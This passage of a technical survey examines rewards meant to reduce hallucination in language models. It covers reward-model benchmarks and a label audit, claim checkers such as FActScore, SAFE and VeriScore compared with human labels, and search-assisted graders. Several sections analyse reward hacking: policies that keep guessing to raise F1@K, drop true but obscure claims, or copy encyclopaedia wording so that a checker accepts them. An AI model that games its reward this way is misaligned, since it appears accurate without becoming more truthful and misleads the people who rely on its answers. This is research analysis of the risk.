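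The top scores were close together. A Skywork reward model with only 3 billion parameters reached 74.9%, against 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4. These scores provide little direct evidence about hallucination, because outside mathematics the labels reflect overall quality. The chosen answers also tend to be longer and to come from larger commercial models, while most rejected ones come from smaller models. Liu and colleagues had criticised earlier tests for the same weakness.

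In a second experiment, which bears more directly on hallucination, Huang and colleagues planted a single factual or safety error in each answer, varying the error's position and the answer's length separately. The accuracy of both reward models and judges depended on the error's position. The judges' accuracy also depended on the answer's length, while the reward models' accuracy was fairly robust to it. If a reward is less sensitive to errors in some parts of an answer, training will do less to remove them there. One remedy is to split the answer into claims and check each one.

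Some of the judges' failures came from how they scored answers rather than from a lack of knowledge. When they scored answers one at a time, they often gave several the same score, which Huang and colleagues counted as a failure. Such ties would waste training data under GRPO. Judges did considerably better when they saw all the answers together and picked one.

Smaller judges trained for pairwise comparison had trouble even giving a usable verdict when they were shown more than two answers. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 71.0% of the pairs in RAG-RewardBench but scored 25.1% when it had to choose among four long answers. In 68.8% of those cases, it didn't give a verdict in the required format. A judge that scores well on pairs may therefore fail in a different set-up.

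### An audit of the labels

All these accuracies depend on the labels being right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which Land had helped to build. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to their overall ability. Land and Bikel treated 114 language models and reward models released between 2023 and 2026 as the test-takers.

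The idea is simple. On a sound item, models that do well elsewhere should pick the labelled answer more often than models that do badly. If the strong models mostly reject the labelled answer while the weak ones often accept it, the label is probably wrong. The method describes each item by a curve:

P(model picks the labelled answer) = c + (d − c) × σ( a × (θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. That makes c the rate for very weak models and d the rate for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one with d fixed at 1 and one with d fixed at 0, and compared how well they matched the data:

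indicator = fit with d = 0 − fit with d = 1

where the fit is the average log-likelihood of the models' responses. Suppose c is 0.5. With d at 0, a very weak model picks the labelled answer half the time, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty does so 25% of the time, and a very strong one almost never does. If this falling curve fits better than the rising one, the indicator is positive and the item deserves a second look.

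The indicator was positive for 874 of the 19,164 items. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 items with the highest values to be mislabelled, excluding items with no single best answer. It based its verdicts on arguments from models on both sides. There was no full human review, but Land and Bikel read the most strongly flagged items and found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors accurately but sometimes upheld a label when neither answer was clearly better. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the remaining models could still share its mistakes.

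Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked, the indicator flagged 6 of 165 items. The researchers treat these as false alarms, in which weak models guessed and stronger ones gave the same plausible wrong answer. The method therefore produces a list of items for people to review rather than corrected labels.

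In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, the indicator flagged 37 of the 380 items in the analysis, or about 10%. Land and Bikel examined the 20 with the highest values and judged about half to be real mislabels. In these, the answer labelled correct vaguely declined to answer, made something up or ignored the requested format. For example, one user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer labelled correct says only that Venus is hot, which is more a failure to help than a factual error, while a rejected answer notes the heat and then describes the imaginary planet.

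Other flagged items had no clear winner. One is a request to compare handheld computers from 1985 and 1988. The answer labelled correct keeps roughly to those years but invents some specifications, while the best rejected answer gives correct specifications for devices from neighbouring years. A reward model meant to penalise hallucination should score the second answer higher, but would lose a point for doing so. If half of the 37 flagged items are mislabelled, about 5% of the labels are wrong and a perfect reward model would score around 95%. The top score of 87.2% may then be about 8 points below the achievable maximum.

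The audit also changes how to interpret RM-Bench results. In the benchmark's hard chat comparisons, where the correct answer is short and the wrong one elaborate, the indicator flagged 32% of items. GPT-4o had often shortened the correct answer until it was useless, such as by reducing a recipe to one sentence. Choosing a full recipe with a small error over that sentence is reasonable, so some of the apparent style bias in chat isn't a fault. But the bias is real elsewhere, as in the hard mathematics comparisons, where the indicator flagged only 3% of items and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right 28.4% of the time.

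Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average across all six parts in the table, agreed with the probably wrong labels on 78% of the flagged items in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data, about 40 million pairs from public sources, may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned their data and choice of model to raise benchmark scores. The training data isn't public, so neither explanation is proven.

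If the same rates held for the factuality part, the extra agreement on 10% of the items would account for about four points, and removing them would lower 84.6% to around 81%. Prior exposure could also have raised the model's score on correctly labelled items, but this method can't measure by how much.

Land and Bikel found that, relative to their own average ability, the six reward models in their panel did better on preference benchmarks and worse on multiple-choice tests with definite answers. The differences were modest and the tests were mostly mathematical, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that preference training teaches a model more about what people like than about what is true.

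### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy matters only if it leads to better answers. The evidence that it does is most favourable for best-of-N selection, where Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality correlated most strongly with the results, perhaps because spotting false statements helps on many tasks.

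The correlation of 0.87 depends on a weak policy, so a developer with a strong one may not see it. The 16 answers to each prompt came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had been trained only on written examples. When the team tried stronger models, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the answers differed less in quality and the signal was weaker.

Benchmark accuracy predicted performance after PPO much less well. The next table shows five of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used to train the same policy. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine general tasks. A comparable model trained by DPO on the Tulu pairs averaged 60.3. The best-of-16 figures come from a different set of tasks, so they aren't comparable with the PPO figures.

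| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. Its base model and the policy are closely related, since both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference between them seems to have been enough to spoil training. Changing the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. The reward model trained only on Skywork data had a different mismatch, because the PPO prompts came from the Tulu dataset.

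Nine reward models matched the policy in both respects and had unflipped labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that had scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top scorer.

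Switching to another benchmark wouldn't solve this. Across the same 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench correlated at 0.96, and neither predicted which models would do badly in PPO. The three models trained on flipped labels probably inflate that correlation, since they do badly on everything.

Liu and colleagues reported a somewhat stronger link between accuracy on RM-Bench and policy performance. They compared the accuracy of four reward models with the mathematics, code and safety results of four policies that other researchers had trained with those models using PPO. The correlation was 0.55, against 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With only four reward models, it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The team also had some freedom in choosing the measure, since they used hard comparisons for mathematics and safety but normal ones for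 code.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Razin and colleagues, which found that a reward model's usefulness in training depends partly on how much its scores vary across the policy's own answers. If the reward model gives all of those answers nearly the same score, the policy learns slowly, even when the reward model is accurate. This dependence on the policy is consistent with the proof by Lamparth and colleagues that benchmark scores alone can't predict the outcome of training.

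The evidence on hallucination is even more limited, because none of these experiments counted the false statements in long answers before and after training. The closest result is the weaker correlation on PopQA, which involved short factual questions and no training.

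## Tests of automatic claim checkers against human labels

Claim checkers count the false statements in a long answer. Most factuality rewards are based on FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore. When a checker supplies the reward, the policy also learns from the checker's mistakes, so researchers have compared checkers' labels with human ones.

### From a biography to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England. The biography states when her reign began, names her parents, and describes how she lost her place in the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage. It ends with the accession of her half-brother Edward VI and Mary's humiliation at her new illegitimate status.

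A language model first extracts the claims. The sentence about her parents contains three: Mary was the daughter of Henry VIII, she was the daughter of Catherine of Aragon, and Catherine was Henry's first wife. Suppose the whole biography contains 12 claims. The checker searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each one, and a language model reads the passages and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Suppose it finds support for 11 claims and rejects the one about humiliation, which no passage mentions. With T for the number of claims and S for the number of supported ones,

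factual precision = S / T = 11/12 = 92%

Min and colleagues chose this biography because high precision hides a gap in it. The text never explains how Mary returned to the line of succession and became queen. Measuring such gaps properly would require a list of everything a good answer should contain, which nobody has for most questions. Researchers instead set a budget K, the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer:

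recall at K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 20, the biography has a recall of 55% and an F1@K of 0.69. An answer with no supported claims has an F1@K of 0. Recall at K measures only the number of supported claims, so 11 supported claims about Mary's coronation banquet would have given the same recall.

While S is below the budget K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K). An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being labelled supported is more than half the current score, which is about 34% for the Mary biography. Once S has reached K, a new claim has to be roughly as reliable as the answer's average so far. As a training reward, F1@K therefore encourages a policy to keep guessing until S reaches K, even when the guesses are probably wrong.

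The choice of K also strongly affects the scores. *HalluLens* (2025) reproduces results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Some researchers set K to the median number of claims among the models they are comparing, so adding a model can change every other model's score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report that the same biographies from one model scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29.

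### What each checker changed

FActScore splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore checks each fact against Wikipedia and averages the share of supported facts across the prompts that the model answers. Refusals and short answers can raise this score, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts beside it. The score also weights every fact equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers it as much as a wrong cause of death.

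Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 to cover topics beyond biographies. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A claim that begins "His notable film credits include" makes a poor search query, so a language model first rewrites each claim to name its subject. Another step drops claims judged irrelevant. Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K.

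Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as checkable. In their tests, SAFE extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It also uses the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step.

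| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | All atomic facts | All atomic facts, rewritten and filtered for relevance | Verifiable claims only |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

Three raters compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was a little unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues skipped SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. But when they ran that check on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

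### Early comparisons with human labels

Min and colleagues paid freelancers to label the facts in biographies that InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity's search-based system wrote about 183 people. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled the same facts, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system. At $4 per biography, human labelling was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so the team built an automatic version with a reported error rate below 2%.

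That error rate is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system. It doesn't measure how many facts the checker mislabels, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Random labels would have missed InstructGPT's human score of 42.5% by only 7.5 percentage points. No single variant had an error rate below 2% for all three systems. The variant that came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. The best variant evidently depends on the kind of text, and training changes the kind of text a policy writes.

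A reward based on individual answers needs accurate labels for individual claims. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled single facts better than the variant whose averages were most accurate, but most of its errors were unsupported facts that it accepted, a tendency that a policy could exploit. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE's developers checked its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, although they used it on 38 topics.

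For VeriScore, three annotators labelled 320 claims using Google results. All three labelled the same 50 of these claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them. Of the 320 claims, the annotators found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together as "unsupported", although the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims in that group.

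Song and colleagues tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching further. Two claims were too vague to check, one was supported, one was weakly contradicted, and the other 11 remained unsettled. A claim labelled unsupported has therefore rarely been shown to be false.

They also used the F1 statistic to measure how well language models' labels agreed with the human ones. F1 here combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the human labels it matched. GPT-4o had the most balanced results, with 0.84 on supported claims and 0.73 on unsupported ones. One failure involved the claim that extra locomotives along a long train spread the pulling force more evenly. A search result contained the same information about "DPUs", the railway term for such locomotives, but the checker missed the connection. Newer models may do better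 at this. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5. However, a better model still can't use evidence that the search didn't return.

### Errors in extracting claims

Language models seldom misstate an answer when they extract its claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misrepresented the answer. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports extraction problems in 11 of 120 passages, mostly small shifts in meaning or claims that were not fully split. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 passages.

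Extraction is less consistent than these results suggest. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Some lists counted the same fact twice or included a song title alone as a supported claim. The score can be unreliable even when the extracted claims are faithful, because S and T both depend on how finely the model splits the text.

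Scoring conventions can matter even more for short answers. Amatya and colleagues gave zero precision to any answer without a verifiable claim. One model mostly answered in one word, so its average precision on a set of fact-seeking instructions was only 10%. It would have been 78% if answers without claims had been left out.

### The 2026 audit of VeriScore

In the most detailed recent test, two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The claims came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five versions of it trained for factuality, with 50 from each model. Two hundred were from biographies and the rest from answers to other factual instructions. The sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of claims relevant and irrelevant to the prompt. The annotators read up to ten web search results for each claim and decided whether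 they supported it, contradicted it or were inconclusive. The analysis counted inconclusive cases as unsupported, as VeriScore does. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

The table shows the agreement on web support. Like Gwet's AC1, Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance.

| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
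| VeriScore and second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the other annotator did, which is a respectable result for an automatic checker. The annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time, however, so the human labels are themselves uncertain. VeriScore's 84% agreement with the consensus labels does not show that it is more reliable than the annotators, because the consensus leaves out every claim on which they disagreed, and those are probably the hardest.

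VeriScore was wrong far more often when it rejected a claim than when it accepted one. Among the consensus claims, the annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, finding support for about a third of the claims it had rejected.

Such errors can change a measured score substantially. VeriScore gave the untrained model a precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's rates applied there, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted and 35% of those it rejected would be supported. The true share of supported claims would then be about 57% (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35), and the checker would have rejected two in five of them. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from a balanced sample of several models' answers and exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed. Amatya and colleagues conclude only that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

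Human labels are not always a better standard than automatic ones. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on pairs of long factual answers. Judges with access to tools such as web search matched the reference labels more often than human annotators did, perhaps because people get tired or run out of time. GPT-4o without tools matched 63% of the labels with one prompt and 78% with another. Labels for short answers can also depend on the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b, up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

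### Changing the evidence

Whether a claim is labelled as supported can depend on the source used to check it. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article, using the same language model to assign the labels. With Wikipedia, precision was about 20 percentage points lower for models that wrote long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. Nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported by web search, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. The change of source also altered the ranking of the models.

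*FactAlign* (2024) used Wikipedia instead of Google in SAFE and compared the number of claims given each label. The counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Long answers tend to have more claims of every kind, so counts can correlate strongly even when one source supports far fewer claims. This means the high correlations don't show that a precision score would stay the same with a different source. *FactAlign* also searched all of Wikipedia, not just one article, and its prompts were not limited to biographies. Its result is therefore compatible with the later finding that the source matters.

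Human annotators who check claims against Wikipedia can also mark true claims as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked unsupported. Seven concerned things the relevant Wikipedia page didn't mention, such as an actor's donations to charity. Three more were labelling errors. In one, a man's own article didn't mention that he had worked at a newspaper, but the article about the newspaper confirmed it.

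Missing evidence is probably most common for obscure subjects. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Language models make more errors about obscure people, but Wikipedia probably also covers them less fully, and the score doesn't separate the two causes.

### When the document is supplied

Checking is simpler when an answer only has to be faithful to a supplied document, because the checker can compare each claim with the text instead of searching the web. Developers can use an entailment classifier, a model that takes two passages and estimates whether the second follows from the first. For example, a manual's instruction to "replace the filter every 10,000 miles" entails that the filter needs regular replacement, but not that a dirty filter damages the engine. MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024, is a checker designed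 to compare claims with documents efficiently. Developers can also use a judge to make the comparison.

In *RAGBench*, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) used a judge of this kind to label about 100,000 answers based on retrieved documents, including contracts, medical papers and product manuals. GPT-4 marked which sentences the documents supported, and an answer counted as faithful only if they supported every sentence. The researchers tested this labelling on DelucionQA, a set of questions about a Jeep manual with human labels for hallucination. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 93% of whole answers and 95% of text spans.

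This agreement is higher than in the VeriScore audit, as one might expect when the checker is given the right document. But the human comparison for faithfulness covered a single manual, and RAGBench's test split of DelucionQA has only 182 examples. Accuracy can also look high when errors are rare. In RAGBench's component datasets, between 1% and 20% of answers contain a hallucination. If DelucionQA is similar, a judge that marked every answer as faithful would be right at least 80% of the time.

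Friel and colleagues also trained an entailment classifier with 400 million parameters on their labels, and it outperformed much larger language models across many of the subjects and tasks. Such a small checker would be attractive as a reward because it could score many answers with little compute. But GPT-4 supplied both the training and test labels, so part of the advantage may come from learning GPT-4's labelling patterns.

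### When the checker becomes the reward

A reward of S / T makes a policy care about whether the checker will accept a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. The chance of acceptance is

q = t × a + (1 − t) × b

where t is the chance that the claim is true, a is the chance that the checker accepts it if true, and b is the chance that the checker accepts it if false. Suppose a policy is 95% sure of a fact about a minor painter, but the checker would find support for such a fact only 40% of the time. If b is 3%, q is 38%. Now suppose the policy is only 80% sure of a fact about a famous painter, for which a is 95%. Here q is 77%. In an answer with a precision of 50% so far, the first claim lowers the expected reward and the second raises it, although the first is more likely to be true.

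Training on this reward teaches the policy to leave out true but poorly documented claims. It may also learn to imitate encyclopaedia wording, since Song and colleagues found that supported claims tended to closely match the search results. Measured precision would then rise even if the policy had become no better at telling true from false. This could be useful in a medical assistant, where users may want only well-documented claims, but less so for local history or recent research.

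F1@K is less strict. Below the budget, adding the fact about the minor painter, which has a 38% chance of acceptance, would raise the expected score of any answer with an F1@K under 0.76. A guess with the same chance of acceptance would also raise it, because the reward depends on whether the checker accepts a claim, not on whether the claim is true.

Penalising only contradicted claims would spare obscure true claims, but it would also spare most invented ones. Few web pages would contradict a false claim that a minor painter won a particular prize, so the checker would usually label it inconclusive. Song and colleagues found contradictions for only 3% of claims, so the policy would have very few penalties to learn from.

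The 97% reliability of accepted claims is good for training because false statements seldom earn credit. Reward hacking could lower that figure, however, and the audit is a weak test of this because only one of its six models had been trained with VeriScore as the reward.

The checker's random errors also matter. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a shortage of evidence that affects all of them equally largely cancels out, but differences in how the checker splits each answer into claims remain. If four answers are about equally accurate, those differences can decide which ones get a positive advantage, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation amplifies the noise.

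## Experiments that build a better learned grader

Claim checkers are too slow to score millions of answers, and ordinary reward models can detect false statements only about subjects covered in their training. Researchers have therefore tried giving learned graders extra help, such as a description of the facts, a search engine, written instructions or access to a language model's internal activations.

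### Early rewards for supported answers

Some of the first rewards aimed at hallucination were developed for summarisation. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit et al., 2023) used an entailment classifier to estimate whether each summary followed from its article, and trained the summariser to raise that estimate. The reward needs no preference labels, but it requires a source text. A policy can also raise the reward by writing short summaries that stay close to the article's wording.

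OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) took questions that came without sources, searched the web, and presented passages to support their answers, so raters could check each answer against its evidence. Both projects then trained reward models on the raters' comparisons of answers. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its reward model gave a low score. Because a quoted page may be wrong, these reward models measured whether the evidence supported an answer more than whether the answer was true.

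Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single score for a whole answer with three reward models, one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one for incorrect or unverifiable facts, and one for missing information. The factual reward applied to each sentence, so the penalty for a false claim fell on the sentence that contained it. A single score doesn't identify which part of the answer was at fault. Developers can also adjust the balance between accuracy and completeness by changing the weight given to each reward.

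### Showing the reward model the facts

Careful labels don't help much if the reward model can't tell which statements are false. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had this problem with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Crowdworkers compared answers to 10,000 prompts, at a cost of about $3,000. They were told to judge the answers on hallucination first and to use helpfulness only to break ties.

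The resulting reward model still missed some of the policy's hallucinations. It had started as a copy of a LLaVA model that often matched images and words poorly, so it shared the policy's weaknesses. One test question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the picture shows a parked motorcycle with no rider. Two versions of LLaVA named a gender anyway. A reward model with the same defect would be unlikely to penalise that answer.

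The remedy, Fact-RLHF, adds human-written text about the image to the reward model's input. Most images come with five captions, and some questions come with three explanations of the correct answer. The preference pairs stay the same, and the reward model receives the extra text both in training and when it scores the policy. If the captions describe a parked motorcycle, the reward model can penalise an answer that mentions a rider even if it misinterprets the image. The policy never receives the captions, so users don't have to supply any. Sun and colleagues also added a penalty for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and a penalty on length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

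The trained model scored 60% higher than other models on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that the team wrote to test for hallucination. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because the model also had better example data and preference training that the others lacked. Captions also leave out most details. One answer that the team presents as an improvement gives the location of a photograph as George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The reference answer, based on a sign, is only that the photograph shows an airport in Houston, which has two major airports.

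### Reward models that underestimate on unfamiliar subjects

Most questions don't come with a written description of the facts, so a reward model will often have to score answers about subjects outside its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that fine-tuning on an unfamiliar subject can't teach a model to work out the right label, because the model lacks the knowledge needed. The model can still lower its loss by learning which label such examples usually have, and it later makes the same guess about other unfamiliar subjects.

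They tested this on reward models trained to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half the answers to familiar training questions were correct. In one version of the data, all the answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, and in another they were all wrong. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions moved towards 1 in the first case and towards 0 in the second, regardless of whether the answers were right.

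For long answers, Kang and colleagues used this reward:

reward = 2 × true facts − 3 × false facts

Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. Suppose a biography of an obscure chemist makes ten claims, three of them true. Its correct reward is (3 × 2) − (7 × 3) = −15. A reward model that has learned to score biographies of obscure people highly might predict +10, as if eight of the claims were true. Training would then make the policy more likely to invent such claims. A prediction that is too low does less harm, because it mostly teaches the policy to leave out details about obscure subjects. The team therefore wanted a "conservative" reward model, which avoids overestimating the reward when it lacks the relevant information.

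To build one, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, and had it answer a set of prompts. The reward for each answer came from FActScore's counts of true and false facts. They then trained another copy of Llama 2 7B, the grader, to predict that reward from the text. Both copies started with the same knowledge, so a subject unfamiliar to the writing model was also unfamiliar to the grader. The writing model got most of its facts about such subjects wrong, and the grader learned to give those answers low scores.

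The standard reward model had the same base model, prompts and labelling method as the conservative one, but its training answers came from GPT-3.5. Some of those answers could earn high rewards for facts that Llama 2 had no way to verify. Only the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward for new answers about unfamiliar subjects.

The team then trained policies by PPO with each reward model. The table shows the average share of facts that FActScore counted as true.

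| Task | Trained on examples only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The policy trained with the conservative reward model stated about as many true facts as the one trained with the standard model, but far fewer false ones. At every level of familiarity, it stated at least as many true facts as the model trained only on examples. If the number of true facts had stayed exactly the same, the shares in the table would imply that false facts fell by about half in biographies and by four fifths in plots.

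The answers became less specific. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model trained on examples named a town, two characters and the actresses who play them. The PPO policy wrote that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. Because FActScore weights all facts equally, the count of true facts can stay steady even when answers lose some detail.

The experiment also doesn't show why the conservative reward model worked better. Its training answers came from a model much like the policy, so it may simply have been more accurate on the kind of text it had to score. This explanation is plausible because a mismatch between reward model and policy spoiled PPO training in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Training on GPT-3.5's answers with the high-scoring unfamiliar ones removed would help to separate the effect of conservatism from the effect of using answers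 similar to the policy's. Both the training labels and the final measurements also came from FActScore, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

### Judges that look things up

A low score for every unfamiliar subject wastes true information that a search would confirm. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that adds fact-checking to an ordinary reward model:

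reward = preference score + factuality score + instruction score

A language model reads the prompt and selects which checks to run. The factual check lists the factual differences between two answers, writes queries about them, gathers evidence, and scores each answer 0 or 1. If two biographies differ only in the birth year, it checks only the birth year, so it needs far fewer searches than FActScore. It misses errors that both answers share. These don't affect which answer wins, but training on such pairs doesn't teach the policy to drop them. The instruction check runs short programs to test requirements such as a word limit.

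The evidence can come from Google or from the language model's memory. The table compares both versions with the reward model and language model they combine. Like RM-Bench, JudgeBench contains pairs in which one answer is factually wrong.

| Grader | RM-Bench chat, normal | RM-Bench chat, hard | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, the reward model alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
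| RewardAgent, from memory | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| RewardAgent, with Google | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |

The search engine lowered accuracy slightly on RM-Bench and by more than seven points on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results misled the system. GPT-4o mini may also have needed little help on RM-Bench, since the closely related GPT-4o wrote the answers.

Breaking the check into steps helped much more than searching. Replacing the steps with a single request to score each answer lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench. The gain on RM-Bench's hard comparisons may be overstated. Land and Bikel found that many of the correct answers there were too short to be useful, and a grader that checks only facts will still get credit for picking them.

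Peng and colleagues also used the graders to choose preference pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 54.8% before training, 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's choices and 55.3% after training on RewardAgent's. The better grader mainly prevented preference training from reducing the model's factual accuracy.

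RewardAgent follows a fixed procedure, whereas *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO to train a judge that decides when to search and which tool to use. The judge earns a reward for picking the answer labelled better, and a bonus for choosing suitable tools only if that pick is right. To produce 27,000 training pairs without annotators, the team had a language model write a question from a document and answer it both with and without the document. They labelled the answer written with the document as better.

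The 7-billion-parameter judge was right on 91.3% of new pairs of this kind, averaged over questions from Wikipedia, science and medicine. GPT-4o with search tools was right on 62.8%. A judge of similar size trained on the same pairs but without tools was right on 68.0%, which suggests that searching contributed a lot to the accuracy.

The labels are doubtful, however. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the labelled answer in only 36% of the medical pairs, far below chance. It may have favoured fluent answers written from memory. Many of those answers may also have been as good as the labelled ones, since language models can answer many medical questions well and an answer based on one document can be narrow. If so, the trained judge could have reached 91% partly by learning to recognise answers based on a document. On RewardBench, which other researchers built, it scored 77.7%, slightly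 below the 78.5% of a judge of the same size that doesn't search.

### Whether the sources support the answer

A search tool can find several pages that agree because they all repeat the same report. Of 256 real answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check of the final answer, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to one original source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to detect this and other misuse of sources.

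The reward model checks an answer against its source documents. It checks whether the main claim cites a relevant document, whether at least two cited sources support the claim, whether those sources are independent, and whether the answer identifies any conflict among the documents. If the sources agree, it then checks that the answer doesn't claim more or less than they support. If they conflict, it checks that the answer attributes each view to its source and weighs the sources' authority and date. The label, from 1 to 7, shows where the answer first fails, and 7 means it passes every check.

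A version with 4 billion parameters gave exactly the right label to 83.9% of 1,160 test items. Most real answers fail in only a few of these ways, so the team built the items by rewriting answers to real questions, sometimes adding documents to create a conflict. Human experts made the final selection, removing items whose labels they disagreed with and many easy ones, so the accuracy doesn't directly predict performance on everyday answers.

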